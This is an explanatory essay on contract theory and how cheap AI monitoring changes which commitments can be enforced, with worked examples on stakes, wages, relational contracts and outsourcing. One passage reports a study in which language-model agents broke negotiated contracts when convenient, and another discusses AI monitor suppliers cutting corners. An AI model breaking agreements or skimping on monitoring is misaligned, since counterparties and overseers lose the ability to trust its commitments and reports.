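# How Cheap AI Monitoring Changes Which Commitments and Contracts Can Be Enforced

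## Why an agreement can be enforced only if a breach can be seen and proved

People who make an agreement often can't check whether the other side keeps it. If a breach would go unnoticed, or if nobody could prove it to a court or anyone else with the power to punish it, the promise does little to change what the other side does. Monitoring, which means gathering information about whether someone is doing what they agreed to do, makes many promises worth having, but it costs money. AI systems can now analyze speech, text, video and computer code cheaply, so they may change which promises people can rely on.

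In *Computer Mediated Transactions* (2010), the economist Hal Varian describes a car-rental agency whose insurance bill depends on how fast its customers drive, because speeding leads to more crashes. Every renter in the example would agree to keep to the speed limit in return for a lower fee. But the agency can't tell who sped, so it can't enforce the promise, and everyone pays the higher price. A transmitter in the trunk that records speed makes the discount possible. Varian admits in a footnote that this is an especially simple case. Drivers who like to speed may end up worse off, presumably because the careful renters had been helping to pay for their accidents.

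### The terms economists use

A principal delegates a task to an agent, as parents do when they hire a babysitter. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to act against the principal's interest when the principal cannot see the action. The babysitter, for example, may ignore the children and spend the evening on the phone. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular guide to that year's economics prize, uses moral hazard to explain insurance deductibles. A driver with full cover may get careless, so insurers leave drivers to bear part of each loss. An insurer that saw every careless act could pay for true accidents in full and refuse claims caused by recklessness.

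A fact is observable when the parties themselves know it. For example, a tenant and a landlord both know that the landlord promised over the phone to fix the boiler. A fact is verifiable when one party can prove it to an outsider, such as a court, who can impose a penalty. If the landlord had made the promise by email, the tenant could show it to a judge. A fact is contractible when it can be verified cheaply enough for an agreement to make payment or penalties depend on it. A taxi fare can depend on the distance the meter records, but not on the driver's good manners.

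The difference between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify matters a good deal in contract theory. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), discusses a coal mine that supplies a power plant next door. If both managers know what the coal costs to produce but no court could establish it, a price tied to that cost looks unenforceable. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole worked out a scheme of challenges and large fines that should lead the mine's manager to state the true cost, but Hart knows of no real contract that uses one.

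An incomplete contract leaves some actions or events without enforceable terms. A lease might cover pets and parking, for example, but not who pays when a tree falls on the shed. In Hart's example, the plant wants pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver cheap high-ash coal. Better monitoring alone would not help the plant, because the contract has no clause about ash.

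Many agreements never go to court. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. One example is a café letting a regular customer pay tomorrow.

A stake is what a party loses if caught breaching the agreement, such as a tenant's deposit. A rent, in economics, is pay or profit above the minimum a party would accept. For example, a waiter who would take the job at $18 an hour but earns $22 has a rent of $4 an hour. That rent is also a stake, because the waiter would lose it if dismissed.

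### Detecting, proving and punishing

Enforcing a term takes three steps: detecting the breach, proving it to whoever can punish it, and imposing a loss big enough that keeping the agreement would have been the better choice. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* describes an ideal contract in which the penalty is high enough that everybody honours the terms.

Monitoring lets a party detect a breach, but it proves the breach only if the record would convince an outsider. A supervisor's recollection or an easily edited spreadsheet may not be convincing enough. Monitoring itself does not impose any loss on the party that breaches.

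In *American Car Rental, Inc. v. Commissioner of Consumer Protection*, Justice Borden (2005), writing for the Connecticut Supreme Court, described a rental company that fitted its cars with satellite tracking. Whenever a car stayed above 79 miles per hour for two minutes, the device sent the car's speed and location to a contractor. The contractor faxed them to the company, which charged the customer $150. A driver who slowed down and then sped up again for another two minutes was charged twice. Some customers learned of the charge only when they returned the car, and some had their cards rejected in shops because the fees had used up their credit.

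The company could detect speeding and had a record of it, but it lost because of the size of the fee. Under Connecticut law, a contract may set compensation for a breach in advance but not a punishment, and the sum must not be greatly out of proportion to the loss the parties could expect. A hearing officer made every assumption in the company's favour and estimated that driving a Plymouth Neon at 80 miles per hour for two minutes caused 37 cents of extra wear. The fee was more than 400 times that. The court upheld an order requiring the company to refund all the fees and stop charging them unless it could justify the amount and get customers' written consent.

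The 37 cents covered wear, maintenance and repairs, but not accident risk, which is the reason for the speed limit in Varian's example. The company also imposed a penalty, whereas Varian imagined a discount for slow driving, which might well have fared better. Courts that allow only compensation limit what monitoring can achieve through contract penalties, however good the sensor is.

Hart's account of lending shows the same limit with no court involved. Suppose a manager owes an investor $120 this year, and the investor can seize the business assets if she doesn't pay. If the assets will bring her only $100 more before they wear out, she does better to default and keep the $120, even if the investor knows exactly what she is doing.

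Some devices seem to impose the loss themselves. Varian mentions car dealers who fit a "starter interrupt", which stops the car from starting if the buyer misses payments. The dealer could already tell when a payment hadn't arrived. The interrupt adds a stake to that existing monitoring, because the dealer can now take away the use of the car without sending anyone to repossess it.

AI systems that make agreements also need something to lose if they break them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts with each other and were then meant to carry them out, and found that the agents broke their contracts when that was convenient. Forbidding breaches outright, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made breaches less common but often made the contracts worth substantially less. The paper concludes that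 an economy of such agents will need real institutional incentives.

The outsider who sees proof of a breach can be a future trading partner instead of a judge, and can punish the breach by refusing to deal with whoever committed it. *Intelligent Technology* (Varian, 2016) notes that a stranger can walk into a bank in a new city and get a very large mortgage because credit agencies keep a history of past loans. Ride-hailing apps similarly show passengers and drivers each other's ratings. Trading partners require less proof than a court does, which makes this kind of enforcement cheaper but more likely to be unfair to someone whose record contains an error.

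### Five thousand years of monitoring devices

Varian's 2010 lecture includes a short history of technologies that made new contracts possible. The earliest he could find was used in Mediterranean shipping around 3300 BC. Merchants who could neither write nor count needed a way to establish what a captain had taken on board. For each barrel of olive oil loaded, someone put a barrel-shaped clay token into a clay envelope, which was then baked and given to the captain. At the destination, the receiver broke the envelope open and matched the tokens to the barrels. The captain couldn't remove a token without breaking the envelope, so the tokens in an unbroken envelope were proof of how many barrels had been loaded.

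In 1883 James Ritty, a saloon owner whose employees were stealing from him, invented a cash register that recorded each sale on a paper tape. He patented it as "the incorruptible cashier". The National Cash Register company later added a drawer and a bell that rang whenever the drawer opened. Varian reports a belief that the register made shopkeepers willing to hire people from outside the family, which let shops grow larger and more efficient. He offers no figures, and this is best read as a plausible story. If it is right, shopkeepers gained more from hiring people they had not dared to employ before than from reducing theft.

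Video rental is a clearer example because the contract itself changed. Shops used to buy tapes from distributors for about $65 each, so they bought few, and popular films ran out. In 1998 the industry moved to a fee of $3 to $8 per tape plus a split of the rental income, with the shop keeping 40 to 60 percent. If customers paid $3 per rental, a shop would need 22 rentals to recover the cost of a tape at the old price, but only four with a $5 fee and an even split. Shops could therefore stock many more copies. The arrangement fails if a shop can hide rentals from the distributor, and Varian credits bar-code scanners, computerised registers and dial-up networks with making it workable.

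Online advertising changed in the same way, from charging for an ad's display to charging only when someone clicks on it. This created a new problem, because an advertiser who pays only for clicks has no direct reason to limit how often the ad appears, and users bear the nuisance. Varian claims only that extra information allows more efficient contracts, and he notes that economists know of cases where it makes things worse.

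### What AI adds

All these devices recorded something simple, such as a number of barrels or a car's speed, and people had to write their agreements around whatever the device could record. Much of what people care about can't be measured so simply. A customer wants the salesperson to explain the cancellation fee before taking payment, and a family wants a care worker to be patient with their father. The evidence of whether this happened is in recordings, messages and reports, and until recently a person had to read or listen to them.

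An AI monitor is an AI system that reads records of conduct and reports whether someone kept the terms of an agreement. Given the transcript of a sales conversation and a term in ordinary language, such as "the salesperson must explain the fee", it can identify where the salesperson explained the fee or report that this never happened. Researchers have begun to test how often these reports are correct.

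Before language models were much good at monitoring, the economist Gans showed, in work on smart contracts (programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically), that more contracts become feasible when compliance is easier to observe and cheaper to verify. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) extend the point to AI agents, which they expect to lower the cost of enforcing contracts, as well as the cost of searching and negotiating.

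Proof is the obvious weak point in using AI to enforce contracts. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, separates the cost of drafting precise terms from the cost of proving a breach. He thinks AI could bring drafting costs close to zero, but doubts that data logs or a model's explanations would satisfy a court. That seems right for a case that rests on the model's output alone. It matters less when the model is used only to find evidence. If it flags the forty-first minute of a recorded call, a judge can listen to that minute, and the recording is the evidence. The AI saves the hours of listening that made the claim too expensive to bring.

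That reading is now very cheap. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for transcription, or 27 cents an hour. It charges for its language models by the token, a fragment of text, and equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 English words. Assuming people talk at 150 words a minute, an hour of speech comes to 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. The table uses OpenAI's rates for its cheapest and most expensive GPT-6 models, and Anthropic's rates for its top general model, from *Claude Fable 5.2*. It includes the cost of a 500-token report on what the model found.

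| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | One hour of transcript | A 90,000-word document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0015 | $0.012 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.12 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.15 | $1.23 |

OpenAI charges a higher rate for long inputs, which could double the cost of processing the document with its models. Models that reason at length before answering also produce more tokens. Another 5,000 tokens would raise the cost of processing the hour of speech with Astra to about 40 cents. Even so, transcribing the speech costs more than having the cheap model read it. For a working year of 2,000 hours of continuous talk, transcription costs $540 and Luna's reading costs about $3.

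These prices have also fallen fast. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80 percent price cut for Luna's predecessor, to 20 cents per million tokens read. The current model costs half that, so the price has fallen tenfold in about four months. OpenAI named document analysis and the sorting of customer conversations among the jobs firms could now afford to run broadly. It has a product to sell, but the prices support its claim. They don't include the cost of making the recordings and having people check what the model flags, or the harm of accusing someone who did nothing wrong.

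### Where the evidence comes from

AI monitors are too new to have a long record, so most of what economists know about cheap monitoring comes from theory and older devices. Formal models show which way pay, effort and hiring should move under stated assumptions, but rarely how far. Before-and-after studies, such as those of trucks with on-board computers, measure changes in real businesses. However, the firms that bought the device first may have differed from the rest, and Varian warns that it is hard to establish causes from retrospective data. Field trials avoid this problem when researchers choose at random who receives the device, though they usually cover one place for a short time. Laboratory experiments can isolate how people react to an observer, but with little money at risk. Surveys and company records provide much more evidence of how widely employers use AI monitoring than of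 its effects. Accuracy tests measure how often a model's report of a breach is correct on cases where the testers already know the answer. The evidence on cartels and arms treaties is mostly case histories, which can show that an agreement held or collapsed under a particular kind of inspection, but seldom whether the inspection was the reason.

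## What agency models predict when watching becomes cheap

Economists use agency models to predict what an agent will do when the principal can see only part of the agent's behavior. These models assume that each side does whatever benefits it most. That assumption is strong, but it lets economists calculate what changes when the cost of monitoring falls.

### Checks, stakes and false alarms

Suppose a caterer has promised to serve fresh fish but could save $50 per event by serving frozen. Call that gain g. The client checks a share p of events. Each check has a detection rate d, the chance that it catches a real breach, and a false alarm rate f, the chance that it reports honest conduct as a breach. If a check reports a breach, the caterer loses a stake F, such as a deposit.

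A caterer who cheats gains g and loses pdF on average. An honest caterer still loses pfF on average, because of false alarms. Honesty therefore pays when

p(d − f)F ≥ g.

In the first case, the inspector never makes a mistake, so d is 1 and f is 0, and charges $40 a visit. If the caterer has $500 at stake, the client needs to check one event in ten, at an average cost of $4 an event. If the caterer can put up only $50, the client has to check every event at $40 each, which may be more than fresh fish is worth to her.

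If an AI monitor can do the same check for $0.40, using delivery notes and kitchen video, the client can check every event, and a $50 stake is enough. A new caterer with no reputation and little money can then make a binding promise. Smaller stakes also help where courts refuse to enforce large penalties, as in the Connecticut car-rental case. However, a court that counts only the client's loss might reject even $50.

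Real monitors make mistakes. If the AI catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of events without one, the stake has to rise to about $59. An honest caterer then loses an average of $2.94 per event to wrongful penalties, about seven times what the check costs.

| Type of check | Share of events checked | Stake needed | Checking cost per event | Average wrongful penalty per honest event |
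|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40, perfect | 10% | $500 | $4.00 | $0 |
| $0.40, perfect | 100% | $50 | $0.40 | $0 |
| $0.40, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 100% | $59 | $0.40 | $2.94 |

Checking less often doesn't reduce this loss, because the client then needs a larger stake. The average wrongful penalty is always g × f/(d − f), so only a more accurate monitor reduces it. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would lower it to 56 cents. The client could also send the $40 inspector to look into every event the AI flags. Since the AI flags 5 percent of honest events, these visits would cost an average of $2 per honest event, still less than $2.94.

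If the client keeps the forfeited deposits, she can pay caterers more to make up for the mistakes, but then she profits from false accusations. If the stake is a job or a reputation, nobody receives what an honest person loses.

The cost of checking can also rule out a deal. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example that works like this in round dollars. An agent can do a job worth $200 to the principal at a personal cost of $100, and the principal must pay $100 for an inspection to find out whether the agent did it. Paying both the agent and the inspector would leave the principal with nothing, so the job isn't worth ordering, even though it would create $100 of value before the inspection cost. If the inspection cost $1, the principal would keep $99.

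Random inspection is another way to save money. The principal could inspect one job in ten and pay $1,000 for each inspected job that passes, or inspect one in a hundred and pay $10,000. The agent earns $100 a job on average either way, but the inspection cost falls from $10 a job to $1. Garbuz and colleagues prove that no contract of this kind is best, because the principal can always save a little more by making the prize rarer and larger. In practice, few people would work for a 1 percent chance of $10,000, and they would have to trust the principal to choose the inspected jobs fairly. Cheap inspection removes the need to pay people this way.

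### Paying for measured results

Often the principal can't see how hard the agent works, only a result that depends partly on luck. In 1979, Bengt Holmström showed that an extra signal of the agent's effort, however noisy, can improve the contract if it adds information the existing measures lack. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses a simpler model that makes it easy to calculate how much of an agent's pay should depend on results.

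Suppose a salesperson gets a fixed salary plus a share β of each dollar of measured results, and that measured results equal effort plus random noise with variance σ². Let r stand for how much the salesperson dislikes risk and c for how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring. If each unit of effort is worth a dollar to the company, the best share is

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

If r and c are both 1 and σ² is 4, the salesperson should get 20 cents of each measured dollar. If a better monitor cuts σ² to 0.25, the best share rises to 80 cents, and effort rises fourfold. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus what the effort and risk cost the salesperson, rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With no noise at all, it would be 0.50. The salesperson's pay depends on luck as much as before, because the larger share offsets the reduction in noise.

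A supervisor could get the same sixteenfold cut in variance by listening to sixteen randomly chosen calls instead of one, if the only noise came from which calls she heard. An AI that reads every call removes that noise. But if the AI marks down everyone with a certain accent, reading more calls won't correct the error.

The formula doesn't determine who gets the extra surplus, because the parties can split it however they like by adjusting the fixed salary. If salespeople are easy to replace, the company can cut the salary until they are no better off than before.

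### Why output can grow while workers lose

Many jobs pay a fixed wage, and the main penalty for shirking is dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, showed that the threat of dismissal works only if losing the job would leave the worker worse off. The employer therefore has to pay a rent, which is also the worker's stake. The smallest yearly rent that makes it worthwhile not to shirk is

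e(r + b)/q.

Here e is what a year of effort costs the worker, in money. The interest rate r measures how much less the worker values next year's income than this year's. Jobs end for reasons other than shirking, such as a move to another city, at rate b, and the employer catches a shirking worker at rate q. Workers who expect to leave soon need a larger rent, because the threat of losing the job means less to them.

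Suppose effort costs a worker $10,000 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and 15 percent of jobs end each year for other reasons. Suppose also that being unemployed is worth $30,000 a year to the worker, counting benefits, free time and the chance of finding another job. The employer then has to pay $40,000 plus the rent.

| Average time before the employer catches a shirker | q | Yearly rent | Wage |
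|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.5 | $4,000 | $44,000 |
| Six months | 2 | $1,000 | $41,000 |
| One week | 52 | $38 | $40,038 |

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and ten empty positions, each of which would produce $42,000 a year. At a wage of $44,000, the firm leaves them empty. If a new monitor cuts the average time to detection from two years to six months, the wage falls to $41,000 and the firm fills them. Before the cost of the monitor, the firm gains $310,000 a year. The original workers lose $3,000 each and the ten new ones receive a rent of $1,000 each, so workers together are $290,000 worse off. Output grows by $420,000, but after subtracting everyone's costs except the monitor's, the gain is only $20,000.

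This calculation holds the value of being unemployed fixed. If every employer bought the monitor and hired more people, anyone who lost a job would find another sooner, which would push wages partway back up. Workers as a group could gain if firms hire many more people when wages fall.

Cheap monitoring lowers the stake required of both the caterer and the employee. This helps the caterer, who had no stake to offer, but hurts the employee, whose stake the employer had been paying for.

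A worker could in principle put down a deposit, so the employer wouldn't need to pay a rent. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, notes two obstacles. Workers may not have the money, and a firm could falsely accuse them of shirking to keep the deposit. A reliable AI record that both sides could inspect would reduce the risk of false accusations. It would also detect shirking faster, so a smaller deposit would be enough and more workers could afford it.

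Acemoglu also describes two studies whose results fit the theory. Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in 1991 and found that those owned by the chain paid higher wages than franchised ones, where Krueger expected closer monitoring. Cappelli and Chauvin studied plants of a single carmaker that paid the same wage everywhere, and found fewer disciplinary dismissals where that wage was high compared with other local jobs. But neither study involved a change in monitoring itself, and restaurants or places can differ in many other ways.

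### Effort moves to what the monitor can measure

Paying teachers for higher test scores may raise scores, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that teachers can achieve this by spending less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes a similar problem at Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992 after California officials prepared to close its repair shops across the state.

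Suppose a carer has two equally valuable tasks, keeping a client's home clean and keeping the client company. The employer can measure the cleaning perfectly and the company not at all. Let k stand for how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. If the carer does some of both tasks without any bonus, and costs are scaled so that k lies between 0 and 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus rate for cleaning of

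1 − k.

If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the carer should get the full value of any extra cleaning. If k is 0.5, the best rate is half that. As k approaches 1, where an hour of cleaning means an hour less of company, the best rate approaches zero, even though the measure of cleaning is perfect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and anyone can check the date. A homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, and a contractor racing for a bonus might neglect them. If the job is worthless without them and the owner can't measure them, a fixed price works best. Deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and the buyer can check its quality.

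If an AI monitor could reliably judge a builder's attention to detail from site video, the homeowner could offer a bonus for speed without encouraging careless work. Bonuses are riskiest when the AI can score only part of the job. A carer who gets a bonus for using friendly phrases may use plenty of them and still rush the visit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can also benefit from separating the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the others to someone on a steadier wage. In their model, better measurement could also give some workers more freedom. Employers restrict personal activities during working hours partly because they can't tell how much work is getting done. A salesperson on commission needs fewer such rules than an office worker on a fixed wage, and performance pay suits people who work from home for the same reason. Holmstrom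 and Milgrom extend the argument to who should own the equipment, which bears on outsourcing.

### Better information can weaken promises and threats

A bonus for work that a manager can see but a court can't verify must depend on a relational contract, a promise the firm keeps to preserve future cooperation. Baker and colleagues show that improving the formal measure of performance can make such a contract unworkable.

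In their model, the firm can combine an informal bonus, paid when the manager sees a real success, with a formal bonus, paid when the worker meets a measure that a court would accept. The formal measure is distorted because on some days it rewards effort that does little good and on others misses effort that does a lot. The variance of this mismatch is 0 for a perfect measure.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, scaled so that a success is worth $1,000 to the firm. The firm discounts the future at 8 percent per period. If it ever breaks a promise to pay an informal bonus, the worker will never trust such a promise again but will still accept a formal contract.

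| Distortion of the formal measure | Formal bonus | Largest informal bonus the worker can believe in | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $70 | $720 | $58 |
| 1 | $460 | $80 | $28 |
| 0.5 | $667 | $0 | $36 |
| 0.06 | $943 | $0 | $59 |

At a distortion of 3, a firm that broke its promise would earn less than $1 per period from the formal contract alone. Breaking the promise would cost it about $58 in every future period, which at 8 percent is worth $720 today, so it can credibly promise a bonus of up to that amount. When the distortion falls to 1, the firm would earn about $22 per period from the formal contract alone. Breaking the promise would then cost it only $6.40 per period, or $80 today, so the worker has no reason to believe a promise of a larger bonus.

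The better measure has cut the firm's profit in half. The worker gains nothing either, because the firm sets the salary just high enough for the worker to take the job. Promising not to use the new measure wouldn't help, since the firm would want to use it as soon as trust broke down. Profit recovers to its old level only when the distortion falls to about 0.06, so the formal measure must be nearly perfect before the firm is better off.

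A better formal measure can also make informal promises more credible. If the measure is so poor that no contract based on it alone would be profitable, a firm that breaks its promise has no profitable alternative. Improving the measure then makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus. Baker and colleagues find cases where neither kind of bonus would work alone but the two work together. They suggest this may explain the pay system at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. About half of a worker's pay there came from piece rates, and the rest came from a year-end bonus based on the supervisor's judgment of things like dependability and cooperation.

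An AI monitor is therefore most likely to damage trust when it is good enough for a contract to rely on it alone but still misses much of what matters. This might happen in customer support, where a company could pay staff based on AI scores of their transcripts and stop relying on supervisors' judgment, even if the supervisors noticed things the scores left out.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can also weaken incentives, by making it harder for a principal to commit to a threat. Suppose a buyer tells a supplier that one late delivery will end their contract, which is worth $1,000 to the supplier. Taking care costs the supplier $150 and cuts the chance of being late from 30 percent to 10 percent. Care saves the supplier $200 on average, which is more than it costs.

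Now suppose an AI system shows the buyer why each delivery was late. In half of the cases, the buyer sees that the supplier is still the best available and keeps the contract. Taking care now saves the supplier only $100, so the supplier stops doing it. Each decision to forgive is reasonable, but late deliveries become more common because the supplier expects to be forgiven. A buyer who foresees this might choose a system that records only whether the delivery was late. That restores the threat of losing the contract, but the buyer will also drop some good suppliers who were late because of bad luck.

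### Giving the monitor a reason to look

A monitor may also shirk. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens.

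Rahman also works out how large the payments need to be. Suppose looking costs the monitor $1 of effort, and the owner secretly arranges a breach in 10 percent of cases. The owner can pay $10 for correctly reporting an arranged breach and $1.11 for correctly reporting that all is well. A monitor who looks every time earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting the effort. One who never looks and always gives the same answer, whichever it is, also earns $1 on average. Guessing is therefore no better than looking, and slightly higher payments make looking the better choice.

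AI monitoring avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human monitors, but the company that supplies it can still save money by running a cheaper model or skipping some of the footage. Garbuz and colleagues raise the same concern about AI-written code, where the buyer can't see which model the supplier used. Planting known breaches among the records gives the supplier a reason to do the job properly and lets the customer estimate the detection rate. Planting known honest cases lets the customer estimate the false alarm rate.

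The method fails if someone tells the monitor which cases are tests. Rahman acknowledges that a worker and a monitor who share what they know could both avoid the effort. Adding another monitor to watch the first may not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of monitors who have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbors. No such chain works if rewards and punishments are limited. For a chain to work, someone in it has to care about more than money, or its members have to be unable to make deals with each other.

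### When workers use AI too

AI also changes the work that employers monitor. A worker can use a chatbot to produce an acceptable report with little effort, but checking every figure in it is still slow. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study what happens when AI saves more effort on careless work than on careful work.

Their worker produces a good result every time with high effort, and with probability s with low effort. The employer sees the result but can't make pay depend on the effort, and can't pay less than zero for a bad result. If cH and cL are the costs of high and low effort, the worker has to receive at least

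(cH − cL)/(1 − s)

for a good result, or low effort will pay better. AI widens the gap between the two costs, so this payment rises even though both kinds of work have become easier.

Suppose a good report is worth $200, careful work costs the worker $100, careless work costs $40, and half of careless reports turn out well. The worker's alternative to the job is worth $15. To get careful work, the employer has to pay $120 for a good report, which leaves the worker with $20 after the effort and the employer with $80.

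AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $90 and of careless work to $10. To get careful work, the employer would have to pay $160, which would leave it only $40. It does better to accept careless work for a flat $25. The reports are then worth $100 on average, so the employer keeps $75, and the worker keeps $15 after the cost of the work. Each is $5 worse off than before, even though AI made both careful and careless work cheaper.

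An employer who foresaw this might ban the tool, but workers can use chatbots without anyone noticing. Fahn and colleagues also show that the loss could spread, because firms may advertise fewer vacancies when jobs are less profitable.

If an AI monitor could verify careful work, the employer could pay $105 for it and keep $95. Workers' use of AI can therefore make monitoring more valuable to employers. But the worker would still be left with only $15, because the employer would no longer need to pay a rent.

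The result depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies in which AI mostly sped up early drafts and helped weaker workers most. If newer systems also make thorough checking easier, the difference in effort between careful and careless work could shrink, and employers would find careful work easier to pay for.

### What theory alone cannot settle

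The deterrence formula gives the stake needed to stop someone who would otherwise cheat, but not how many people would cheat. If only five caterers in a hundred would serve frozen fish unchecked, the $0.40 monitor and its wrongful penalties cost $334 per hundred events, or $67 for each breach prevented, assuming nobody collects the lost stakes. If half would cheat, the cost per breach prevented is less than $7. A trade in which few people would cheat may be better off without monitoring, even when each check costs almost nothing.

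These models also treat willingness to work as fixed. Employees who resent being monitored might do less of their unmonitored work, and experiments on control have tested whether people respond this way. The wage formula doesn't estimate how many more people firms would hire at a lower wage, so it can't show whether workers as a group gain or lose. Answering that question requires data on hiring and pay from places where monitoring has already become cheaper.

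## What theories of the firm predict about hiring, outsourcing and company size

A company that leases coffee machines to offices can employ technicians to repair them or pay an outside business for each repair. Cheap AI monitoring helps the company check on both its own staff and its suppliers. Theory therefore doesn't predict in general whether AI will make companies larger or smaller, only which costs would have to fall further for each result.

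### Why companies exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that managers direct so much work inside companies because buying each task on the market has its own costs. A coffee company, for example, would have to find a repairer, agree on a price and enforce the agreement every time a machine broke, whereas it can tell an employee where to go next. But directing work gets harder as a company grows, so a company should expand until organizing one more task costs as much as buying it. AI could lower both costs, so we can't use Coase's argument to predict whether companies will grow or shrink until someone measures which cost has fallen more.

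Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), explained the firm as a way of monitoring teams. In their example, two men load heavy cargo onto a truck, and nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do more. The remedy is a boss who watches them, can replace them, and keeps whatever money is left after paying them. Keeping the remainder gives the boss a reason to watch carefully, which is one answer to Rahman's question of who will monitor the monitor.

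An AI that could judge each worker's effort from video would let one boss supervise many more crews, which favors large companies. It would also let a customer pay two independent movers according to how much each lifted, without a boss to supervise them.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

Oliver Williamson stressed a different danger in buying from outsiders, known as hold-up. One side spends money that pays off only within the relationship, and the other side then demands better terms.

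Suppose an independent technician could spend $6,000 worth of time learning the quirks of the coffee company's machines, and that doing so would save $10,000 in repairs. The knowledge is useless without a store of special parts and service records, which the company owns. If no contract covers the learning, the two sides bargain over the $10,000 afterwards. With an even split, the technician gets $5,000, less than the $6,000 her time was worth. She foresees this and doesn't learn the machines, although learning them would have created $4,000 of value.

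Williamson's remedy was to bring both sides into one company. But an employee can also refuse to learn something if her boss might not reward her for it. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that a merger changes who holds residual control rights, the rights to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to companies with many workers and assets.

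Suppose the technician owns the store of parts and records. If bargaining breaks down, she can repair the same machines for other customers and earn $8,000 from what she learned. She won't accept less than that from the coffee company. If they split the remaining $2,000 evenly, she gets $9,000, so the learning is now worth its $6,000 cost.

Giving her the store leaves the company with less reason to make investments that depend on it, such as winning new customers. When a contract can't reward either side's investment, ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more.

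AI could change this by making it possible to write the investment into a contract. If a model could assess the technician's knowledge from recordings of her repairs, and a court would accept the result, the company could promise her $7,000 for learning the machines. She would then learn them no matter who owned the store. In Grossman and Hart's theory, ownership stops mattering for incentives once contracts cover everything that affects the value of the deal. Who owns what then depends on other things, such as whether one owner can send the nearest technician to each job.

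As with the ash in Hart's coal example, though, a good monitor can't fill a gap in the contract. If the company introduces a machine nobody thought of when they signed, the owner of the parts store can still decide whether to stock parts for it.

### When to employ and when to contract

A contractor who owns her van pays for its repairs, so she has a reason to drive it carefully. If she earns a fee per job, she also has a reason to work quickly. An employee on an hourly wage in a company van has less reason to do either. If sensors and an AI monitor let the company see how employees work and pay them accordingly, it no longer needs drivers to own their vans, so it can grow by buying the vans and employing the drivers.

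A repair contractor who earns a fee per job may choose a quick fix that fails three months later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about tasks that compete for attention implies that an employee on a steady wage gains less from rushing, so a company may employ technicians to protect quality. If an AI could check each repair from photographs, parts lists and the machine's sensor data, the company could refuse to pay for bad work. It could then outsource repairs safely and employ fewer people.

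Suppose a repair by an employed technician costs a company $100, plus $30 lost through slow work and neglected vans. A contractor's repair costs $90, because she fills quiet hours with work for other customers, but the company loses $40 through poor repairs and arguments about them. Before AI monitoring, each option costs the company $130 per repair.

| What AI monitoring improves | Employed technician | Contractor | Cheaper choice |
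|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 + $30 = $130 | $90 + $40 = $130 | Neither |
| Mostly the view of employees at work | $100 + $10 = $110 | $90 + $35 = $125 | Employ |
| Mostly the check on finished repairs | $100 + $25 = $125 | $90 + $10 = $100 | Contract |
| Both, by half | $100 + $15 = $115 | $90 + $20 = $110 | Contract |
| Both, completely | $100 + $0 = $100 | $90 + $0 = $90 | Contract |

If employees and contractors initially cost the company the same in total, it should hire if the loss on employees falls by more dollars than the loss on contractors, and outsource if it falls by less. Halving both losses favors contractors here only because the loss on them started larger. When both losses disappear, monitoring no longer affects the choice, and the company compares $100 for employees with $90 for contractors. A company with enough machines to keep its own technicians busy all day might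 find employees cheaper.

Records of location, hours and speed help an employer more than they help someone buying a finished repair. AI can also judge the content of work, so it may favor outsourcing more than older devices did. This is a guess about whether AI will reduce the losses from hiring or from outsourcing more, but American trucking offers a test of how on-board computers affected the choice between the two.

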